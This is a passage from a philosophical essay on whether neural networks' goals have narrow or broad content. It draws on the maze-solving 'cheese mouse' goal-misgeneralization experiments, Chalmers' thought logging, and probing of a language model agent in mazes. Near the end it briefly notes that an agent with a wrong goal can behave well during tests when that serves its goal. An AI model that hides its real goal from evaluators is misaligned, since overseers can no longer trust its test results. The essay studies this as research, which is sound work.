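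Training can play the role of evolution here. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the network's training error. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks what drove the changes to the weights. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anybody heard about it. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", since most people would still write that Warsaw is the capital. If its task had been to name the capital, the same answer would fail. Williams argues that predicting text and learning from human ratings select for different tasks, since training on text isn't affected by whether a likely sentence is false.

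By the same test, the two mice have different goals. The cheese team's program checked whether the mouse was on the cheese's square, so it would not have rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner, but the corner team's program would have. This is a twin-earth case, because one network's state means cheese and the other's means the corner, although their weights are identical. When the cheese is moved out of the corner, both mice make the same moves, but the cheese team's mouse goes wrong by its own standard, like the prospector, while the corner team's mouse reaches its goal.

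However, this verdict has little support. The two programs would have given different rewards only for steps that neither mouse ever took, and every reward that changed the weights was the same for both networks. If a network's function comes only from its role in raising those rewards, the two networks have the same function, and the rewards give no reason to think that function is reaching the cheese rather than the corner. To assign the networks different functions, one has to trace the rewards back to the line of code that produced them, but swapping that line for the other team's would have changed nothing in either network.

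Fodor raised a similar objection to theories that base content on learning. If a student who has just learned to recognise dogs would also have responded to a fox on the last day of lessons, the student may as well have learned "dog or fox". Saying that the teacher meant dogs brings in the teacher's intentions, which already have content. The mice avoid this problem more easily than the student because their reward rule is code, and one can work out what it would have rewarded without asking what anyone meant. This is harder when people do the grading. A false answer that convinces the grader gets the same reward as a true one, so Williams's test may support "what the grader approves" over "what is true", even if the graders were told to reward truth.

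Another objection comes from cases where a creature benefits from something it doesn't respond to. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind animals called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state can't mean red, because it helped the kimu by corresponding to places free of predators. Pietroski thinks the kimu plainly want to see something red. Anyone who agrees with him should probably also say that the cheese team's mouse is trying to reach the corner.

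Defenders of teleosemantics disagree about how to choose between such candidates. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls it a problem if a theory permits several contents where science and common sense accept only one. By that standard, a theory might not be at fault for leaving the mouse case undecided, because science and common sense haven't settled on one content for it. Dretske at one point held that a creature's states have determinate content only if it can learn new ways of detecting the same thing, which the bacteria can't do. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which leaves a complete list of cues that a state could stand for. For a network, the list is complete once its designers freeze the weights.

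### Lucie's credit score

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) starts from a case in which the content of a network's output matters to a customer. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a network called SmartCredit scores her 550 out of 1,000, which is too low to qualify. SmartCredit learned from millions of past cases that human assessors had scored. Lucie asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness, and neither the network's weights nor a record of its calculations helps her.

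Cappelen and Dever argue that the answer lies outside the network. They adapt existing theories of this sort, which they think depend too much on peculiarities of human beings. For SmartCredit's judgment that someone is a high risk, they adapt Saul Kripke's account of reference, on which a word's causal history ties it to what it stands for. In SmartCredit's case, that history runs back through training to the assessors' judgments.

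Suppose SmartCredit took a shortcut and marked Lucie down because she follows fans of French film on Twitter. If history and use determine what the score means, her 550 is still a statement about her credit and may be false. If present dispositions determine it, the 550 partly means that she follows fans of French film. In that case the score may be quite accurate, and Lucie can complain only that the bank misread it. Cappelen and Dever's approach fits much better with how the bank and its customers treat the score.

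The approach would presumably give the cheese team's network a state about cheese and the corner team's a state about the corner. It is less convincing in this case, because nobody reads the mouse's inner state as a message, and a theory suited to scores and statements may not suit goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* also acknowledges that most work on teleosemantics has concerned states that resemble beliefs rather than desires, so the theory is less developed for goals.

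The table gives each theory's verdict on the two mice. It also includes a third network that got the same weights by luck, when someone filled a file with random numbers. That network is a version of Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary duplicate of a man, which lightning creates in a swamp.

| Theory | Cheese team's network | Corner team's network | Network made by luck | Are the two mice twins? |
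|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational semantics, all lawful situations | Corner | Corner | Corner | No |
| Informational semantics, training mazes only | Cheese or corner, undecided | Cheese or corner, undecided | Depends where it runs | No |
| Teleosemantics, by the rule behind the reward | Cheese | Corner | None | Yes |
| Teleosemantics, by the rewards received | Undecided | Undecided | None | No |
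| Cappelen and Dever's externalism, if it covers goals | Cheese | Corner | Probably none | Yes |

The lucky network could still acquire contents under teleosemantics. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that Swampman would acquire contents once he began learning from feedback.

The table also shows that machine-learning researchers have taken a side, perhaps without noticing. To say that the mouse learned the wrong goal, they have to identify goals by what a network is disposed to do. The training reward in goal misgeneralization is correct, so if the rule behind the reward fixes the goal, the network has the intended goal, and what looks like the pursuit of a proxy is a mistake about how to reach that goal.

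### Whether Fodor's theory yields the fewest twins

As Fodor stated it, his theory yields no twin-earth cases between exact duplicates. The same is true of any other theory that bases content on dispositions. Duplicates share their dispositions whatever their training data were like, so experiments can't change this result.

If the rule behind the reward fixes content, every network that learned a proxy from ambiguous training has a possible twin with a different goal, namely the network another team would have got by rewarding the proxy. The measure proposed for minds was the share of concepts or goals for which the real thing and a look-alike coincide during learning but differ later. On this version of teleosemantics, all the proxy goals that agents learned from correct rewards count towards that share if we drop the requirement that the agent can't tell the two things apart. On Fodor's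 theory, none of them do. The results of the coin and cheese experiments are the same whichever theory is true, so they can't by themselves establish that networks have many twin-earth cases.

Fodor couldn't easily accept that there are no twin-earth cases, though. He said that twins such as the jade carvers have different contents, and that the generalizations a broad psychology misses about them are spurious. If the carvers in both valleys have one content, "jadeite or nephrite", then a broad psychology misses no generalizations about them, and he had none to dismiss. He also started from the premise that nothing inside a head can guarantee a content, just as having ears doesn't guarantee having siblings. But on the theory as he stated it, a person's inner mechanisms and the laws of nature together guarantee one, at least for words that don't rely on experts.

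Aydede concludes that Fodor hardly gave up narrow content. The mapping conception paired each set of surroundings with a broad content, and Fodor's later theory joins those broad contents with "or", leaving out any that are impossible under the laws of nature. This supports Fodor's view that psychology needs only one kind of content, but only because broad content now plays the role of narrow content, and not because twins are rare.

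Fodor can assign different contents in the two valleys only if he restricts which situations count, as he told Aydede he meant to. That restriction makes twin-earth cases possible again. Suppose a firm runs copies of the corner-seeking network in two sets of mazes, one with cheese in every corner and the other with a bowl of water in every corner. If only the local mazes count, the same state can be about cheese in one copy and about water in the other. Networks could have more of these twins than people do, because engineers often copy networks, while nobody can put copies of one carver into a hundred valleys.

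Aydede would keep both readings. He thinks the unrestricted one is better for explaining and predicting a creature's behavior, and the local one for understanding how it navigates its actual environment. On the unrestricted reading, the mouse's goal is the corner, which at least fits where the mouse goes when the cheese moves.

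## Whether narrow goal descriptions predict better

Engineers usually ascribe a goal to a network to predict what it will do next. We can therefore compare goal descriptions, without first settling which theory of content is right, by writing down what each one predicts and then running the mouse to see which prediction holds.

### Four descriptions and three mazes

Suppose the designers of the corner-seeking mouse try it in three mazes. In the first, the cheese is in the top-left corner, as it was in training. In the second, the cheese is on the far side and the top-left corner is empty. In the third, solid wall fills the whole top-left part of the maze, so that corner no longer exists, and the cheese is somewhere the mouse can reach.

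Someone might describe the mouse's goal in any of these ways:

- It wants cheese, because cheese is what the reward was for.
- It wants the corner, because that is where it is disposed to go.
- It wants cheese or the corner, and either will do.
- It has a narrow goal, which pairs surroundings with things pursued, as on Fodor's mapping conception: {(trained with a reward for cheese, cheese), (trained with a reward for the corner, the corner), …}.

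| Description | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | No familiar corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese | Goes to the corner | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese |
| Wants the corner | Goes to the corner | Goes to the corner | Unclear |
| Wants cheese or the corner | Goes to the corner | Goes to whichever is nearer | Goes to the cheese |
| Narrow mapping | Goes to the corner | Depends on the mouse's training | Depends on the mouse's training |
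| What the mouse does | Goes to the corner | Goes to the corner | Unknown until someone tries it |

All four descriptions predict correctly when the cheese is in the corner, so training did not rule any of them out. When the cheese is elsewhere, only "wants the corner" is reliably correct. "Wants cheese or the corner" is correct only when the corner is nearer than the cheese.

The maze without a corner shows that "the corner" is a vague description of the mouse's goal. If the goal is the square where the top wall meets the left wall, the mouse has nothing to head for in this maze. If the goal is to get as far up and to the left as possible, the mouse should stop beside the new block of wall. Both goals lead to the same moves in training and when only the cheese has moved, so a designer who has corrected "cheese" to "the corner" still can't tell from those mazes which goal the mouse has. The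 mouse might also go straight to the cheese, which would suggest that it had a weaker attraction to cheese that its attraction to the corner had always overridden.

The mapping predicts surprisingly badly. Once the designers add that this mouse trained with a reward for cheese, the mapping returns "cheese", which gives the wrong prediction when the cheese isn't in the corner. The mapping can predict no better than the broad contents it contains. If those contents came from a theory based on dispositions, both pairs would give "the corner" and the prediction would be right, but "wants the corner" gives the same prediction without the mapping. The mapping adds only what the engineers already knew, that two mice with the same weights will make the same moves in the same maze.

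One could instead pair the goal with the present maze and ignore the mouse's history: {(cheese in the corner, the corner), (cheese elsewhere, the corner), (no corner, ?)}. Exact duplicates would share this mapping too, and it is correct for every maze in which someone has tested the mouse. But it only records test results, so it can't be used to predict the mouse's goal in an untested maze, such as the one with no corner.

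### Which failures count against broad content

The failure of "wants cheese" counts only against the designers' choice of cheese. "Wants the corner" also describes the mouse by something outside it, and that description succeeds. Evidence against broad content in general would have to be behaviour that no description in terms of outside things could predict, or that such descriptions could predict only in a needlessly roundabout way.

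The cheese team's mouse and the corner team's mouse might be a case where broad content predicts behaviour in a roundabout way. If the rule behind the reward fixes the goal, one mouse wants cheese and the other wants the corner, though they behave identically in every maze. A psychologist who uses only broad content can still predict that the cheese team's mouse will go to the corner, by supposing that it wants cheese and falsely believes cheese is always there. But the only evidence for this belief is the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

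*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises this problem for AI agents in general. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit an agent equally well, so an interpreter's answer depends partly on choices made beforehand. But the two explanations of the mouse's behavior are not quite equal. A mouse that wanted cheese and was wrong about its location would presumably look elsewhere after finding the corner empty, while a mouse that wanted the corner would stay. The network also receives a map with the cheese marked on it at every step. Someone could defend the false-belief explanation by adding that the mouse never learns from what it sees, but each such addition strengthens the case for "wants the corner".

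### A trained mouse with two goals

The mouse in the three mazes is simpler than the trained networks that researchers have examined. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese placed at random in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. They ran it in about 5,000 new mazes where the cheese lay outside that block and the route to the cheese branched off from the route to the top-right corner, so the mouse had to take one or the other.

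The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so "wants the corner" would have been wrong most of the time and "wants cheese" more than a quarter of the time. Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the choice from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the maze's path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. This gave the right answer in 82.4% of mazes, removing nearly two fifths of the errors that "wants cheese" would make. Roughly, the mouse goes for the cheese if it is close and for the corner otherwise.

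The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the mouse's behavior even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. A mouse can't walk through walls, so an efficient cheese-seeker would ignore straight-line distance. Seeing cheese nearby seems to attract the mouse, however long the route. The pattern was mostly the same in over a dozen other networks trained with the cheese in larger or smaller regions.

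Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues. This can be written as the mapping {(cheese close, cheese), (cheese far away, the corner)}. Unlike a record of test results, the mapping also applies to new mazes. But cheese, corners and distances are all features of the maze, so a supporter of broad content could accept the whole description.

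Whether such a description counts as narrow depends on how strict one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that narrowness can come in degrees. A content is narrower the further one has to depart from the actual world to find an exact duplicate that lacks it. If the reward fixes the goal, "wants cheese" is false of a duplicate that another team trained with a different reward. "Goes for nearby cheese and otherwise for the corner" is still true of that duplicate. It would be false only in stranger surroundings, for example if someone fed the same network a warehouse plan on which the symbol for cheese stood for a parcel. Most of what a designer gains in prediction comes from this moderate step towards narrowness. A still narrower description, true even in the warehouse, would not improve predictions for someone who only runs the mouse in mazes.

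### What a description that travels is good for

The strongest reason to want narrow descriptions is that people often have a network without knowing much about its history or where it will run. A company that downloads a model has the weights but may know little about the training data. An evaluator testing a model before release can't foresee everywhere customers will use it. Both need a description that stays true when the same weights run in a different setting.

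Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the related argument that researchers should explain AI systems by their beliefs, goals and similar states, using evidence from inside the systems. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running list of a system's goals and beliefs. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

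If the content of these states depends partly on the surroundings, an interpreter can't write the log from the network's weights and activity alone. Chalmers offers three ways to deal with this. One is to give the interpreter facts about the surroundings, though the relevant facts may be unknown, just as nobody in 1750 knew the chemistry of water. Another is to record only narrow content, which he thinks may be enough for many purposes in interpreting AI. The third is to use facts about the surroundings where they are available and fairly narrow descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". He expects this third approach would usually lose little explanatory power.

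Chalmers raises the idea only as a possibility and doesn't test it on a system. His example also shows that the two sides disagree little in practice. For the mouse, the equivalent description would be something like "the top-left of whatever grid it is shown". Supporters of both narrow and broad content would choose this description, the former because it remains true of the network in other mazes and the latter because it corrects the mistake about cheese.

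### Too coarse or too fine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a practical weakness in the mapping conception, which defines what kind of thing a narrow content is but gives no procedure for finding the narrow content of a particular state. The conception also allows functions that no mind could compute. The procedure by which a mind gets from surroundings to contents is what matters for psychology.

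For a network, engineers at least have all the weights, so they can find out what the mouse does in any maze by running it there. But someone who does this no longer needs a goal description. The network that Mini and colleagues studied has 3.5 million weights, and looking at them doesn't help a person predict where the mouse will go. A description short enough to be useful has to generalise over mazes, and the obvious way to do that is to name features that mazes share, such as corners.

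Stich raised a different objection, that narrow contents are too coarse for science, although he showed how to put them into words using brackets. Suppose someone trustworthy tells both Stich and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there is a fat cat in the room. Both then believe there is a fat cat in the room, so both believe [there is a fat cat in the room]. But many sights and sounds would have given Stich this belief and left Keller without it, so a science of how minds work has to distinguish their states. Stich would therefore classify mental states by their causal links with stimuli, behaviour and each other, which he calls "fat syntax".

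The objection applies well to networks. One mouse might recognise cheese by its colour and another by its shape. Both want [cheese], but if the designers paint the cheese blue, only the first mouse will fail to recognise it. Anyone trying to predict failures would want to know about this difference, which the bracketed description omits.

Kenneth Taylor replied on Fodor's behalf that the mapping can draw finer distinctions than the brackets do. If there are any surroundings in which Keller's thought and Stich's would have different broad contents, the two thoughts have different narrow contents. By the same reasoning, the colour mouse and the shape mouse might have different narrow goals, because they could have come to pursue different things in a world where cheese was blue. Stich answered that this makes narrow content much too fine-grained. Nearly any two people differ in some such way,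 so only exact duplicates would share a thought.

That answer is damaging in human psychology, which has no exact duplicates to study. It matters less for networks, because a developer may run thousands of copies of one set of weights, and a description that fits only those copies is still useful. But the developer will also train new versions with different weights. A description restricted to exact duplicates can't apply to them, so predictions about new versions need a description that can, such as "tends to learn a fixed location when the reward is always in one place".

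### Whether narrow content does any work

In *Narrow Content* (2018), the most thorough attack on the idea, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that narrow content can't do the jobs its supporters have given it, which include explaining action. They don't deny that it exists. In *Précis of narrow content* (2020), they point out that anyone can make a narrow content by assigning the same content to every possible thought. Duplicates will then share it, but it will explain nothing. The question is whether any narrow content meets further requirements that would make it useful.

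One such requirement is that a thought's content and the circumstances in which it occurs should together determine whether it is true. A test case is Mirror Man, whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. He thinks "That is human" twice at the same moment. The thought in one half of his brain is about a person on one side of him, and the thought in the other half is about a wax figure on the other side.

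1. The two thoughts are exactly alike on the inside, so they must have the same narrow content.
2. One thought is true and the other is false.
3. Something in the circumstances must therefore account for the difference. It can't be the world, the thinker or the time, because these are the same for both thoughts.
4. One could count the thought itself as part of the circumstances. But then every thought could have the same content, with the circumstances accounting for all differences in truth, and content would have nothing left to do.

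Supporters of narrow content have made several replies. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's book doesn't separate indexical thoughts (those involving words like "I" and "that") from other thoughts, so many of its arguments are irrelevant. *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content"* argues that the real dispute is over whether content depends only on what is internal, and that this doesn't require two qualitatively identical thoughts to have the same content. The two halves of Mirror Man's brain are different internal things, even if they match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another suggestion, that the two halves are in effect two thinkers, but adds that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples this reply doesn't address. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, agrees that their framework is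 badly suited to the question, but thinks a more traditional one strengthens the case against narrow content.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for predicting what a mouse will do, because it mostly concerns truth and what people can know without evidence. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne say themselves that they discuss the explanation of behaviour only briefly. Their general challenge still applies, though: a supporter of narrow goals has to name a use for them. In the three mazes, the mapping never predicted better than a well-chosen broad description. The remaining use is to describe what duplicates with different histories have in common, and a description based on dispositions can do that too.

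### Looking for a goal inside the network

Philosophers have suggested several ways to find a mental state's narrow content. One is to imagine the same state in many different surroundings and work out its broad content in each. It is hard to say what counts as the same state in a person, but easier in a network, where engineers can hold the weights fixed. They still need a theory to determine the broad content in each case.

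Daniel Dennett proposed looking for the environment a creature is ideally suited to, where it succeeds at everything it tries to do. For the mouse, this is presumably a maze with cheese in the corner. A mouse that wanted cheese and a mouse that wanted the corner would do equally well there, so we still couldn't tell which goal the mouse has.

Another option is to look at the network's internal activity. Chalmers distinguishes two sorts of evidence about what an internal state represents, namely information (what the state varies with) and use (what it makes the system do). Researchers often test for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from a network's activity. They test for use by changing the activity and watching what happens. Chalmers notes that probes suit beliefs better than goals. Researchers can train a probe for beliefs if they know the relevant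 facts, such as where the pieces are on a board, but to train one for goals they would already need to know the system's goals.

Mini and colleagues found both sorts of evidence in their mouse. About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and eleven of these marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used them, the researchers replaced the activity in the eleven channels with activity from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

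When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage to a high value, the mouse often ignored the cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. But they couldn't send it to every part of the maze, and moving the cheese worked better than editing the channels, so the network probably tracks the cheese in other ways that they didn't find.

This evidence helps decide whether the mouse wants the corner or wants the cheese but has a false belief about where it is. The network registers the cheese's position and sometimes heads for the corner anyway, which is hard to attribute to ignorance. A test of behaviour alone would have to rule out the false belief indirectly, for example by checking whether the mouse left the empty corner.

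### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried a similar approach on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. They gave the model a maze as rows of text symbols, with A marking its position and G marking the goal, and told it to reach G in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time, in mazes from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

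Probes recovered a blurred map of the maze from the model's activity just before it began to reason in writing, correctly identifying the contents of about 70% to 76% of squares. A simpler kind of probe identified only 39% on mazes of the same size, so the model doesn't seem to store the map in a straightforward form. The better probe detected the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as goals. Its top prediction was, on average, less than two steps from the actual goal.

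The map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% as the model reasoned, while the next move became easier to decode. A separate decoder predicted that move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer plans mostly could not be decoded. The best accuracy for the first five moves together was 7.3%, though this is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

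Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with its decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves would have been the best available if the map were correct. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% would have been right on the map. They take this to mean that many failures came from a faulty picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness, which matches the distinction between a false belief and a wrong goal.

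The 57.9% probably overstates how well the decoded map explains the model's mistakes, because the model has only four moves and two are often equally good, so some mistakes will fit a wrong map by chance. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. Averaged over the five sizes, about 87% of moves were the best available in the real maze. Someone who knew the task and could see the surroundings would therefore have predicted the model slightly better than someone who relied on the probe. Arghal and colleagues suggest that picking one square for the goal ignores the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps did better than the real maze, but extra candidates also make it easier for a move to count as right.

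The evidence that the model uses its information about the goal is weaker than for the mouse. The researchers replaced the activity in one layer of the model with activity from a maze in which the goal or the agent had moved, and the model's move did not change in any of 456 attempts. Replacing the activity in all layers at once changed the move every time, but that is much like showing the model the other maze. The information about the goal seems to be spread across many layers, and nobody has yet isolated a part that steers the model as the cheese channels steer the mouse.

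The probes are also limited in what they can show about goals, because the goal was always the square marked G, both in the instructions and in the probes' training data. A probe that finds this square may have found the place the model is trying to reach, or only the place where there is a G. The training data don't settle which, just as the mouse's training mazes didn't settle whether it should pursue cheese or the corner.

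### What tests of behaviour have to add

Telling such possibilities apart requires situations in which they lead to different moves. Arghal and colleagues reflected and rotated their mazes, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, which is good evidence that it wasn't aiming for a particular corner. An agent like the mouse would have failed many of these tests.

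The model's behavior around useless keys was more revealing. In some mazes, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the route with the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent that ignored keys should have done so about half the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games.

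The probes could not have found this attraction, because they could only label a square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding. Researchers who look inside a network find what they thought to look for, and a behavioural test can show that they left something out. But behavioural tests can also mislead, as Arghal and colleagues point out, because an agent can fail from lack of skill, and an agent with the wrong goal can behave well during a test if doing so serves that goal.

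The two kinds of evidence are most useful when used in turn. The channels in Mini and colleagues' mouse suggest that cheese attracts it even when it heads for the corner. The obvious next test is to wall off the corner and see whether the mouse goes to the cheese, however far away it is, or to the most corner-like place it can still reach.
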